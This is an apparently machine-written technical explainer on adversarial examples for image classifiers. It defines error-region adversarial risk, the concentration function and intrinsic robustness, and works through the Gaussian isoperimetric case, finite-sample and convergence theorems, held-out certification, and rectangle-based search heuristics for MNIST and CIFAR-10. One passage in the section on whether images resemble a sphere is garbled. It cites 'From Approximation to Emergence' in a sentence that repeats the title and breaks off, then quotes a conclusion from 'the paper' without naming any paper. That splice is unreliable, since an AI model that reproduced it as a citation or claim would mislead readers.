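# Estimating concentration and intrinsic robustness of image datasets from samples

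## What is being estimated: error regions, concentration and intrinsic robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The best-known examples are images. An image classifier is a program that assigns each image one of a fixed list of labels. It may label a photograph correctly but mislabel an altered copy that a person can't distinguish from the original. Szegedy and colleagues drew wide attention to this effect in deep neural networks in 2014. Researchers then proposed many defences, but later attacks broke most of them.

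By 2018 some theorists were asking whether it was impossible to defend classifiers against adversarial examples. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved that on one artificial dataset any classifier that makes even a few mistakes must have mistakes close to almost every input. Other groups proved similar results for other mathematically convenient distributions. All of these proofs rely on a property of the distributions called concentration, which means that every set of non-negligible probability is close to nearly everything else. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of real photographs, so researchers have to estimate from data whether it has this property. They want to estimate intrinsic robustness, the best robustness any classifier could have if it gets at least a certain share of ordinary images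 wrong.

### Perturbations, budgets and datasets

A classifier receives an image as a list of n numbers, one per pixel for a greyscale image and three per pixel for a colour one. A perturbation is a second list of n numbers that the adversary adds to the first. The perturbation budget ε caps the perturbation's size, which is measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any number. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

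*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) uses budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for small colour photographs with pixel values from 0 to 1. Image files usually store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so the ℓ∞ budget lets the adversary shift every value by up to eight steps. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids. Shifting all 3,072 values in a photograph by 8/255 produces a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74, which exceeds the ℓ2 budget. An ℓ2 adversary can change a single value by 0.5, half its range, which exceeds the ℓ∞ budget. Both are narrow models of an attacker, who could also crop or rotate the picture.

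Three datasets recur in this literature. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. ImageNet contains much larger photographs, and its usual version has a thousand classes.

The standard defence is adversarial training, which at each step attacks the current classifier within the budget and then trains it on the attacked images with their original labels. The attack is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the budget. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) knew of no other method whose gains in ℓp robustness a third party had confirmed. Two years later, Zhang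 and Evans still counted it among the few heuristic defences that nobody had broken, but found the resulting classifiers unsatisfactory, even on CIFAR-10.

### Adversarial risk is the size of an expanded error region

Let μ be the probability distribution of images, c the function that gives each image its true label, and f a classifier. The error region E is the set of all inputs x with f(x) ≠ c(x). The clean error, or risk, is the probability μ(E) that an image drawn from μ falls in E.

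The ε-expansion of E, written E_ε, is E together with every point within distance ε of it. Adversarial risk is the probability that a random image x has some point x′ within distance ε for which f(x′) ≠ c(x′). These two definitions fit together in three short steps:

1. The adversary beats the classifier on x exactly when some x′ within ε of x satisfies f(x′) ≠ c(x′).
2. The points with f(x′) ≠ c(x′) are the points of E. So the adversary succeeds exactly when x lies within ε of E.
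3. The images within ε of E are E_ε by definition. The adversary's probability of success is therefore μ(E_ε).

With ε = 0 this is the clean error. Nothing else about the classifier matters, including its architecture, its training and the shape of its decision boundary elsewhere. This leaves the geometric problem of determining how much a set of given probability grows when its border moves outward by ε.

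It can grow very fast, so an error region too small to find by random sampling can still be close to nearly every point. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on 20 million random points. They then ran an attack that could move only along the sphere, and it found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest pair was 1.25 apart.

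### The concentration function and the identity

Now forget the classifier and look only at sets. The concentration function h(α, ε) is the smallest probability that an ε-expansion can have, among all sets of probability at least α:

h(α, ε) = inf { μ(A_ε) : μ(A) ≥ α }.

If h is close to 1 for a small α and a small ε, the distribution is concentrated, meaning that the ε-expansion of any set with measure at least α covers nearly all of the probability mass. The intrinsic robustness at risk threshold α is the highest value of 1 − μ(E_ε) over all classifiers with clean error at least α.

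Intrinsic robustness equals 1 − h(α, ε). Later papers credit this identity to *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018; published at AAAI 2019).

- No classifier does better than 1 − h. Take any f with clean error at least α. Its error region E has probability at least α, so it is one of the sets over which h takes the minimum. Hence μ(E_ε) ≥ h(α, ε), and the robustness of f is at most 1 − h(α, ε).
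- Some classifier does that well. Take a set A of probability at least α whose expansion has probability h(α, ε), or as close to it as one likes if no set attains the minimum exactly. Let f give the true label everywhere outside A and any wrong label inside. Its error region is precisely A, so its adversarial risk is μ(A_ε).

The second half deserves some suspicion because no training procedure is involved. Its classifier is a valid mathematical function, but it is defined to give the true label everywhere except on a region chosen for its slow growth. The true labels also do not affect the answer, since h depends only on where the images lie and on the norm. This is the basis of Zhang and Evans's objection that concentration ignores what makes a classification task hard.

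Textbooks on concentration mostly fix α at one half, whereas a good classifier errs on a few per cent of images. Mahloujifar and colleagues show how to apply the one-half case to these smaller error regions. Suppose a budget b is large enough that every set of probability at least one half expands to cover all but a share s of the images, and suppose the clean error exceeds s. Then the adversarial risk at budget b must exceed one half. If it did not, the images farther than b from the error region would have probability at least one half. Expanding this safe set by b would cover at least 1 − s of the images and so overlap the error region, whose probability exceeds s. Some safe image would then lie within b of an error, which is a contradiction. Since the expanded error region has probability above one half, expanding it by b again covers at least 1 − s of the images.

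### Why the definition needs a minimum error

A classifier that agrees with the truth on every possible input has an empty error region. The expansion of an empty set is empty, so the classifier's adversarial risk is zero at any budget. If such classifiers were allowed, intrinsic robustness would be 100% for every dataset and therefore uninformative. The definition excludes them by requiring clean error to be at least a risk threshold α. Researchers usually set α near the error rate of the best existing classifiers, so that intrinsic robustness describes what is possible at about their level of accuracy.

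Because h can only rise as α rises, classifiers less accurate than the threshold face a limit at least as strict. The limit does not apply to classifiers more accurate than the threshold. A "perfect" classifier must be correct on every input, not just on natural images. A classifier that labels every natural image correctly may still err on inputs that no camera would produce. Those errors add nothing to its clean error, but if natural images lie within ε of those inputs, its adversarial risk is above zero.

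### Other definitions of a successful attack

Much of the experimental literature uses a different definition of a successful attack. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the competing definitions by what each compares with f(x′), the classifier's output on the perturbed image.

| Definition | The attack succeeds when | A perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|
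| Error region | f(x′) differs from the true label of x′ | always has zero adversarial risk |
| Prediction change | f(x′) differs from f(x) | can have large adversarial risk |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) differs from the true label of x | can have large adversarial risk |

The last column follows from how each definition treats changes that cross a real border between classes. If the budget is large enough to turn a 4 into a real 9, a perfect classifier changes its answer from 4 to 9. This is correct under the error-region definition but a failure under the other two.

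If no perturbation within the budget changes an image's true label, x and x′ have the same true label, so the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions coincide. The prediction-change definition also agrees with them if the classifier is correct on x. If the classifier is wrong on x, the error-region definition counts a success without any perturbation, while the prediction-change definition counts one only if a perturbation changes the prediction. When true labels are stable, the error-region and prediction-change risks therefore differ by at most the clean error.

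Outside these conditions the disagreement can be large. Diochnos and colleagues calculated it for a simple learning problem on random strings of bits, where the true rule is "all of these particular bits are 1" and the learner outputs a rule of the same form. Suppose the true rule involves 4 bits and the learned rule 100. By their formulas, an adversary must flip about 50 bits on average to change the prediction, but at most 5 on average to reach an input that the learned rule gets wrong. Measuring only changes of prediction would therefore overstate the learned rule's robustness about tenfold.

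The stability condition is reasonable for images at the usual budgets, because a shift of eight brightness steps does not turn a frog into a truck. This justifies comparing 1 − h(α, ε) with published robust accuracy, which testers measure against the original label. The comparison is not justified for budgets large enough to change what a person sees. It is also questionable for pictures that have no single right label, because the error-region definition assumes one true label for every input, as Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) note in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*.

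The choice also determines whether a theorem needs α. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses prediction change, and its limits on robustness apply even to a classifier with no errors, because any division of the images into classes has borders and some images must lie near them.

### The Gaussian case, worked through

Mathematicians know h exactly for a few distributions. The most useful is the standard Gaussian in n dimensions, with distance measured in ℓ2. Its coordinates are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1.

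Ford and colleagues introduce the result through an older puzzle about fences. Among all plots of land with a given area, which needs the least fencing? A round one. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality answers the same question with probability in place of area, and there the most economical set is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. Writing Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the one-dimensional standard normal variable, it states that for every set A

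μ(A_ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ(A)) + ε),

with equality when A is a half-space.

The half-space of all points whose first coordinate is at most t has probability Φ(t). Expanding it by ε moves its flat boundary out by ε, so its probability becomes Φ(t + ε). If the half-space has probability α, then t = Φ⁻¹(α), and the expanded half-space has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε). In the 1970s, Borell and, independently, Sudakov and Tsirelson proved the hard part, that no other set of probability α has a smaller probability after expansion. Therefore h(α, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε).

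Take a classifier that errs on 5% of inputs and an adversary with an ℓ2 budget of 1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.05) = −1.645,

h(0.05, 1) = Φ(−1.645 + 1) = Φ(−0.645) ≈ 0.26.

No classifier with at least 5% clean error can be robust on more than about 74% of inputs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) use the same calculation in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* and round the limit to 75%. Other values of α and ε give the following limits.

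| Clean error at least | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 86% | 54% |
| 1% | 91% | 63% | 25% |
| 5% | 74% | 36% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% | 24% | 4% |

The formula does not contain the dimension n, although people attribute the phenomenon to high dimension. Dimension matters because it determines the length of a typical input, about √n, and so the relative size of the budget. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a typical Gaussian point has length 55, so a budget of 3 is roughly 5% of the input's length, yet it is enough to lower the limit for a 5%-error classifier to 9%. In three dimensions, the same budget would be larger than the length of a typical input.

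Similar results hold for other simple spaces. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) uses an isoperimetric inequality to derive bounds for data on a sphere that hold whatever the shape of the boundary between classes. For uniformly random strings of n bits, Diochnos and colleagues showed that flipping about 1.17√n bits, or 117 bits at n = 10,000, is enough to raise the risk from 1% to 50%. Mahloujifar and colleagues, in *The Curse of Concentration*, place these examples in a broad class called normal Lévy families. In these families, once typical distances are rescaled to about 1, the share of points farther than b from any set of probability one half shrinks at least as fast as a constant times exp(−k·b²·n), for some fixed k. Perturbations of order 1/√n are then enough to defeat any classifier with constant error. They remark that natural spaces seem more likely than not to belong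 to such a family, but they leave open whether the space of photographs does.

### Which way each bound points

There are two ways to learn something about h for real images, and they bound it from opposite sides.

The first is to search for a slow-growing set. Because h is a minimum over all sets, any set the search finds gives an upper bound on h and therefore a lower bound on intrinsic robustness. Suppose a search finds a set of probability 5% whose ε-expansion has probability 12%. Then h(0.05, ε) is at most 0.12, and intrinsic robustness is at least 88%. If trained classifiers with about the same clean error reach only 50% robustness at the same ε, concentration cannot explain the gap between 50% and 88%.

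The search shows that a robust error region exists. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) caution in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* that this does not mean any learning algorithm could produce a classifier with that error region, and that finding one may be infeasible. A search can show that a dataset is not concentrated, but it cannot prove that it is. If the best set found expands to 60%, the distribution may be concentrated, or the search may have missed a better set.

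The second way is to prove a theorem about the distribution that gives a lower bound on h. The theorem has to cover every set at once, as the Gaussian inequality does. A lower bound on h gives an upper bound on intrinsic robustness, and only an upper bound of this sort can establish that robust classification is impossible at a given error rate. The proof requires an assumption about where images come from, such as a uniform distribution on a sphere, a Gaussian, or a smooth generative model. If real images don't satisfy the assumption, the theorem doesn't apply to them. Even when it does apply, the best classifier might not reach the upper bound. In the Gaussian case the half-space does reach it, so intrinsic robustness is exactly 74%, but for other distributions the true limit may be much lower than the bound.

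There are good reasons to doubt that images resemble a sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a textbook treatment from 2026, suggests that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)

The sphere, used as the model case, is a poor likeness of real data, which may lie closer to a structured manifold (a curved surface inside the larger space). The paper concludes that high-dimensional concentration is "likely not by itself" the explanation for adversarial examples in practice.

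Gilmer and colleagues had already seen a sign of this on MNIST. Their sphere looks the same in every direction, but the digits vary a great deal along a few directions and hardly at all along most others. They took a half-space facing one of the directions of greatest variation and positioned it to hold 1% of the probability. The average ℓ2 distance from an image to that set was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with 0.7% error, the average distance to the nearest error was 1.3. A half-space facing a direction of low variation held only 0.01% of the probability, yet its average distance was just 0.084. The distance therefore depends strongly on the set's orientation, and a search has to find a good orientation from only a finite sample of images.

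## Estimating concentration from samples, and when the estimate converges

We can't compute h(α, ε) directly for photographs because the distribution μ is unknown and there are too many sets for any computer to try. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar and colleagues replaced both the distribution and the collection of sets with manageable substitutes.

In place of μ they used the empirical distribution μ̂, which puts weight 1/m on each of m sampled images. The empirical probability μ̂(A) of a set A is simply the share of the sample that lies in A. In place of all sets they used a set family G, such as all unions of ten balls. The problem then becomes:

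minimise μ̂(E_ε) over all E in G, subject to μ̂(E) ≥ α.

With α = 5%, this means finding a region from the family that contains at least 5% of the sampled images and has as few other sampled images as possible within distance ε. ĥ(α, ε, G) denotes the minimum on the sample, and h(α, ε, G) denotes the minimum over the same family under the true distribution.

Restricting the family also guards against overfitting to the sample. If G contained every set, E could consist of just 5% of the sampled images. If no two sampled images lie within ε of each other, expanding E by ε adds no other sampled images, so the expansion still contains 5% of the sample. The estimate of intrinsic robustness would then be 95%, the highest possible value, whatever the distribution. But under a continuous distribution, a finite set of points has probability zero, so E is too small to be eligible. With 10,000 random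 points from Gilmer and colleagues' sphere, choosing E this way would give an estimate of 95% for every budget below 1.25, even though that space is provably concentrated.

### The finite-sample theorem

The trick is an extreme case of a more general problem. If a set is fixed in advance, the share of a large sample that falls in it will be close to its probability. But a search returns the set that did best on this particular sample, partly by luck. Learning theorists face the same problem with classifiers chosen to minimise the error on a training sample. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), a survey of the field, gives the standard answer, proved by Vapnik and Chervonenkis, that the procedure is reliable in the limit exactly when sample averages converge to true averages for all the candidate functions at once, which is called uniform convergence.

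Mahloujifar and colleagues build the requirement into their theorem. Let φ(m, δ) be an upper bound on the probability that, in a sample of m images, at least one set in G has a sample share that differs from its true probability by δ or more. They call such a bound a complexity penalty. Let φ_ε(m, δ) be the corresponding bound for G_ε, the collection of all ε-expansions of sets in G. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2(φ + φ_ε),

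h(α − δ, ε, G) − δ ≤ ĥ(α, ε, G) ≤ h(α + δ, ε, G) + δ.

In the proof, a sample is good if, for every set in G and G_ε, the fraction of sample points in the set is within δ of the set's true probability. A sample is bad with probability at most φ + φ_ε. The published statement has an extra factor of 2, which makes no practical difference. The rest of the proof assumes a good sample.

- For the right-hand inequality, choose a set E in G that has true probability at least α + δ and whose expansion has true probability h(α + δ, ε, G), or as close to it as one likes. The sample share of E is at least α, so E satisfies the constraint in the sample problem. The minimum ĥ(α, ε, G) is therefore at most μ̂(E_ε), which is at most μ(E_ε) + δ.
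- For the left-hand inequality, let E be the set that attains the minimum on the sample. Its sample share is at least α, so its true probability is at least α − δ. That makes h(α − δ, ε, G) at most μ(E_ε), which is at most μ̂(E_ε) + δ, or ĥ(α, ε, G) + δ.

With α = 5% and δ = 1%, the estimate lies between the true value for 4% sets minus one percentage point and the true value for 6% sets plus one percentage point. The true value here is the minimum over G, so the theorem does not show whether a much better set exists outside G.

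Applying the theorem requires values for φ and φ_ε, which usually come from the VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the sets in a family can pick out every possible subset. In the plane, half-spaces can pick out any subset of the three corners of a triangle. They can't do this for any set of four points. For example, no straight line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other. Half-spaces therefore have VC dimension 3 in the plane, and n + 1 in n dimensions. A family of VC dimension d can divide m points in at most (m + 1)^d ways, far fewer than 2^m when m is large. For any one division, the chance of an error of δ shrinks exponentially in mδ². Adding up these chances over all the divisions gives penalties such as Prescott and colleagues' penalty for half-spaces, 8·exp((n + 1) log(m + 1) − mδ²/32).

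### Simple sets can have complicated expansions

The theorem needs a penalty for the expansions as well as for the sets, and expansions of simple sets are not necessarily simple.

Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) give a counterexample in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*. Each set in their family is a single point in n dimensions with integer coordinates. The family has VC dimension 1, because no set in it contains two points. Expanding a set by 1 in ℓ∞ turns its point y into a cube around y. Consider n test points, where the i-th has −1 in position i and 1 everywhere else. If every coordinate of y is 0 or 1, the i-th test point is within distance 1 of y exactly when y has a 0 in position i. Choosing the zeros of y therefore selects any subset of the n test points, so the expansions have VC dimension at least n. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, expansion raises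 the VC dimension from 1 to at least 784.

The VC dimension of the expanded sets can even exceed the number of pixels. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, start with k images so far apart that their ε-balls don't overlap. For each of the 2^k subsets of these images, they build a set with one new point near each image in the subset. No two sets share a point, so the family has VC dimension at most 1. But when each set expands by ε, it takes in exactly the images in its subset. The expansions therefore pick out every subset of the k images, so their VC dimension is at least k, and k can be arbitrarily large. This means that the VC dimension of the original family alone cannot bound the complexity of the expansions.

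Expansion can also make a family simpler. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that for n-bit strings, an adversary who may flip all n bits reduces the VC dimension of the robust errors to 1. This is because every non-empty set then expands to the whole space.

For some families, expanding a set gives another set in the same family. Expanding a half-space in any ℓp norm only shifts its boundary, and Cullina and colleagues proved that half-space classifiers keep VC dimension n + 1 under ℓp-bounded attacks. A union of balls becomes a union of larger balls. For ℓ∞, Mahloujifar and colleagues use the region outside a collection of rectangles. If the rectangles are disjoint, expanding that region shrinks each of them by ε on every side and leaves a region of the same kind.

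### Sets defined by neural networks

Mahloujifar and colleagues could not apply their theorem to a more obvious family, the sets that a neural network of fixed size can mark out. Networks can approximate almost any region, and theorists already had complexity bounds for them, but the theorem also requires a bound for the expansions of the sets, and in 2019 nobody had a suitable one. They tried network-defined sets anyway and saw a large generalisation gap, with sets that grew slowly on the images used in the search growing much faster on other images.

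The later paper *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) bounds the VC dimension of the robust errors. If each image has at most k permitted perturbations and the original family has VC dimension d, the bound is of order d log(dk). Stored images have whole-number brightness values, so k is finite. A budget of eight steps either way allows 17 values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, so k is at most 17^3072 and log k is at most about 8,700. For a network family with d equal to one million, the bound is about 8.7 billion, up to a constant factor, whereas CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images.

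Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026) take a more general route in *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure Has Finite Sample Complexity*. They prove that any fixed architecture built from the standard layers has finite VC dimension, even with unbounded weights. The proof relies on a class of well-behaved sets that is closed under projection, so adding "there exists" to the definition of a set in the class gives another set in the class. An ε-expansion is defined this way, since x belongs to E_ε if there exists a point x′ of E within ε of x. The expansions of network-defined sets therefore have finite VC dimension too.

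So a finite bound exists, and the remaining obstacle is its size. Kratsios and colleagues give no usable constants, and arguments of this type tend to produce loose bounds. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* removes the "there exists" from the formula for the points near a disagreement between two half-space classifiers, and gets a bound of order n³. For MNIST, where n is 784, n³ is nearly 500 million, even though these regions are far simpler than those a deep network can produce.

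### The convergence theorem

For a fixed family, more images only bring the estimate closer to h(α, ε, G). To reach h(α, ε) itself, the family has to grow along with the sample. Let G(T) be the family at complexity level T, for example all unions of T balls. Let m(T) be the sample size at that level and δ(T) the sampling error allowed. Mahloujifar and colleagues require four conditions:

1. The complexity penalties of the families G(T), at sample size m(T) and error δ(T), have a finite sum over all T.
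2. The penalties of their ε-expansions also have a finite sum.
3. The allowed error δ(T) tends to 0.
4. The family minimum h(α, ε, G(T)) tends to the true concentration function h(α, ε).

If h is also continuous in α at the chosen threshold, then the sample minimum ĥ(α, ε, G(T)) converges to h(α, ε) with probability 1.

The finite sums are there so that the Borel–Cantelli lemma applies. This lemma states that if the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen. Here the event at level T is that the finite-sample inequalities fail, which has probability at most twice the sum of the two penalties. With probability 1 there is therefore some level beyond which the inequalities hold every time. From there on,

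h(α − δ(T), ε, G(T)) − δ(T) ≤ ĥ(α, ε, G(T)) ≤ h(α + δ(T), ε, G(T)) + δ(T).

As T grows, the errors δ(T) go to zero and the families approximate the best sets more closely. Since α − δ(T) and α + δ(T) both tend to α, both ends of the inequality then converge to h(α, ε) by continuity.

The result is false without the continuity requirement. For example, a distribution might consist of two clusters that are far apart, one with 30% of the probability and one with 70%, where every point in a cluster is within ε of every other point in it. At α = 30%, the best set is the small cluster, which gains no probability when expanded by ε, so h is 30%. But in about half of all samples, the small cluster will contain slightly less than 30% of the images. No set inside it is then large enough, and the best alternative expands to about 70%. The estimate therefore keeps jumping between roughly 30% and roughly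 70%, however large the sample gets.

Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that two concrete constructions meet the conditions. For ℓ∞ the family consists of the regions outside T rectangles, and for ℓ2 it consists of the unions of T balls. In both cases they ask for at least T⁴ images at level T. The VC dimension of these families is of order nT log T, and the failure bound in the proof is

8·exp(nT log T log m − mδ²/128).

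With m = T⁴ and δ = 1/T, the positive term in the exponent is 4nT(log T)² and the negative term is T²/128. Since T² eventually outgrows T(log T)², the bounds shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Zhang and Evans later extended both the finite-sample and convergence results to searches that also account for labels.

Convergence alone is a weak recommendation, because it doesn't guarantee that an estimate is accurate at the sample sizes people have. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that consistency, the analogous property of learning algorithms, gives no control over how fast an algorithm converges. Even Memorize, an algorithm that merely stores its training examples, is consistent. Similarly, with vastly more samples than there are possible MNIST images, even the trick of choosing individual sampled images would give the right answer at almost every threshold,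 because the sample would reveal the probability of each possible image. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, so there are 256^784 possible images, or about 10^1888.

### How many images the theorems need

Take the schedule from the proof with n = 784, the dimension of MNIST. The failure bound is informative only once its exponent is negative, which requires

T²/128 > 4 · 784 · T (log T)², or T > 401,408 (log T)².

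With natural logarithms, the two sides are equal at T ≈ 1.4 × 10⁸. The sample size T⁴ is then about 4 × 10³² images, compared with 70,000 in MNIST.

That comparison is a little unfair, because the schedule also makes δ less than one part in a hundred million. A researcher would accept an error of one percentage point, or even ten. The table below fixes δ and gives the sample size at which the exponent becomes negative. The half-space figures use the constant of 32 from Prescott and colleagues, and the rectangle figures use the 128 above.

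| Family and image size | δ = 10 points | δ = 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Half-spaces, MNIST (n = 784) | 44 million | 5.6 billion |
| Half-spaces, CIFAR-10 (n = 3,072) | 190 million | 23 billion |
| Ten rectangles, MNIST | 5.2 billion | 630 billion |
| Ten rectangles, CIFAR-10 | 22 billion | 2.6 trillion |

For half-spaces and 30,000 CIFAR-10 images, the exponent in the bound is negative only if the error δ exceeds 5.8. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case.

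Loose constants explain only part of this. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) quotes a classical result, with matching upper and lower bounds, that estimating the minimum error rate over a family of VC dimension d to within δ takes on the order of (d + log(1/η))/δ² samples, where η is the permitted chance of failure. For half-spaces on MNIST and an error of one percentage point, d/δ² is about 7.9 million, which is over a hundred times the size of the dataset even before including the unspecified constant. But the lower bound is for the worst possible distribution, and real images may need far fewer samples. Prescott and colleagues needed far fewer on artificial Gaussian data in 784 dimensions, where their half-space estimate came within one percentage point of the known answer after about 1,000 samples.

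### What certifies the published numbers

The published estimates of intrinsic robustness rest on a much simpler procedure and don't depend on any of these sample sizes. The researchers split the images into a training half and a held-out half, and search by any method for a set that grows slowly on the training half. They then fix that set and count how many held-out images lie in it and how many lie in its ε-expansion.

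Once the set is fixed, each of the m held-out images either lies in its expansion or doesn't, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution. If the expansion has true probability p, the standard error of the measured share is √(p(1 − p)/m), which doesn't depend on the number of pixels or the VC dimension of the family of sets.

Prescott and colleagues report a half-space for CIFAR-10 whose expansion, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, contains about 6.3% of the held-out images. With 30,000 held-out images the standard error is

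√(0.063 × 0.937 / 30,000) ≈ 0.0014,

or 0.14 percentage points. The one-sided 95% upper limit is 6.3% + 1.645 × 0.14%, about 6.5%. Over five random splits of the data they observed a standard deviation of 0.13 points, which is about what this formula would lead one to expect.

A full certificate also requires counting the held-out images in the set before expansion, because the set's true probability must be at least α. With α set to 5%, the half-spaces contained 5.22% of the held-out images on average. Suppose a single set matched the averages, with 5.22% before expansion and 6.28% after. If we allow a 2.5% chance of error on each count, the set's true probability is at least 4.97% and its expansion's is at most 6.55%. So with 95% confidence, h(0.0497, 8/255) is at most 6.55%, and some classifier with at least 4.97% clean error is robust on more than 93.4% of images.

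This guarantee requires that the held-out images play no part in choosing the set. Mahloujifar and colleagues violated this condition slightly by using test images to choose T, the number of rectangles or balls, but the effect is probably small. If they had compared 20 values of T on 10,000 test images, dividing the permitted chance of error by 20 would safely correct for the choice. For an expansion of about 18%, this would raise the margin from 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points. Reserving a third portion of the data for choosing T would avoid the problem.

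The estimate also requires deciding correctly whether an image lies within ε of the set. This takes a simple calculation for half-spaces, balls and disjoint rectangles. For a set defined by a neural network, one would have to check whether any perturbation within the budget moves the image into the set, usually with an attack such as PGD. Attacks sometimes miss perturbations that exist, which would make the count too low and could make the supposed upper bound on h false. Network-defined sets are therefore difficult to use even with the held-out method, which doesn't require their VC dimension.

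Counting on held-out images changes the results substantially. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best region that Mahloujifar and colleagues found with rectangles had an expansion containing 13.69% of the training images but 18.13% of the test images. This gap of 4.4 points is too large to be chance in the test sample, since binomial error on 10,000 images would be about 0.4 points. Based on the training figure, intrinsic robustness would be 86% or more, but the test figure supports only 82%.

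### Three sources of error

A search on the training sample returns some set E and the estimate μ̂(E_ε). Prescott and colleagues split the difference between the truth and this estimate, h(α, ε) − μ̂(E_ε), into three parts that add up to it:

- modelling error, h(α, ε) − h(α, ε, G), which arises because the best set may not belong to the family;
- finite-sample error, h(α, ε, G) − ĥ(α, ε, G), which arises because the sample is not the distribution;
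- optimisation error, ĥ(α, ε, G) − μ̂(E_ε), which arises because the search may miss the best set in the family.

The finite-sample theorem controls only the finite-sample error, and only with far more images than anyone has. The convergence theorem shows that both this error and the modelling error vanish in the limit, but it gives no bound at any particular T. For a fixed family, such as the half-spaces, the modelling error may never vanish. Neither theorem covers the optimisation error, because both concern the exact minimum on the sample. The searches in use are heuristics with no guarantee of finding that minimum, as Prescott and colleagues acknowledge for both their own method and the earlier one.

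The errors that the theorems don't control can be very large. On Gaussian data with α = 5% and an ℓ∞ budget of 1, the true h is 26%, but the rectangle search returned a set whose expansion contained 90% of the test points. A richer family can reduce the modelling error, but it increases the finite-sample error and usually makes the search harder.

The modelling and optimisation errors both make h look too large. The finite-sample error can go either way, but it tends to make h look too small, as in the rise from 13.69% to 18.13%. Measuring on held-out images removes that bias. The result is an upper bound on h that may be too high by an unknown amount.

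A set is part of its own expansion, so h(α, ε) is at least α, which limits how far an estimate can be too high. At α = 5%, the rectangle estimate of 18.13% could be up to 13 points too high. The half-space estimate of 6.28% can be at most 1.3 points too high, apart from sampling error, even though no theorem guarantees that half-spaces fit the data well or that the search worked well.

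## Searching with rectangles and balls

Finding the set that grows least is a combinatorial problem that is too hard to solve exactly, even within a simple family of sets. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore wrote two heuristic searches, one using rectangles for ℓ∞ and one using balls for ℓ2.

### Rectangles around the dense images

The ℓ∞ search starts from a guess that similar images form dense clumps with space between them, because small perturbations rarely change what a picture shows. If an error region includes even the edge of a clump, expanding it will soon take in the rest, so a good error region should stay at least ε away from every clump. Mahloujifar and colleagues put rectangles around the clumps and use everything outside them as the error region. In n dimensions, a rectangle is the set of images whose n numbers each fall within a given range.

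For a given budget ε, risk threshold α and number of rectangles T, the search goes as follows.

1. For each training image, compute the distance to its 50th nearest neighbour in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute differences over all pixels. A short distance means that the image is in a crowded area. UVASRG's *NeurIPS 2019 Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), a blog post from the research group, describes this as an estimate of density. Sort the images from the most crowded to the most isolated.
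2. Take the densest share q of the images and divide them into T groups by k-means. This standard algorithm alternates between assigning each image to the nearest of T centres and moving each centre to the middle of its group.
3. Around each group, draw the smallest rectangle that has the group's centre as its own centre and contains all the group's images.
4. Enlarge every rectangle by ε on each side. The error region E is everything outside all the enlarged rectangles.
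5. Count the training images in E. If they make up at least α of the total, try a larger q, and otherwise a smaller one. Keep halving the interval of possible values until it is no wider than 0.005, which takes eight rounds.

The last step works because a larger q leaves fewer images outside the rectangles. In Mahloujifar and colleagues' plots for CIFAR-10, the probabilities of E and its expansion both fell as q rose. The best q is therefore roughly the largest that still leaves a share α of the images in E.

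The rectangles contain many more images than the search uses to build them. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best q was 0.734, so the T groups held 73% of the training images. But 86% of the training images were inside the original rectangles and 94% inside the enlarged ones.

### Why the count is never too low

After fixing E, Mahloujifar and colleagues find the share of images within ε of it by counting the images outside the unenlarged rectangles.

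Suppose an image x lies inside one of the original rectangles. The adversary can change each pixel value by at most ε, so every image it can reach from x is inside the enlarged version of that rectangle. No point of E is inside an enlarged rectangle, so x is safe. Every image at risk therefore lies outside all the original rectangles, so the count includes it.

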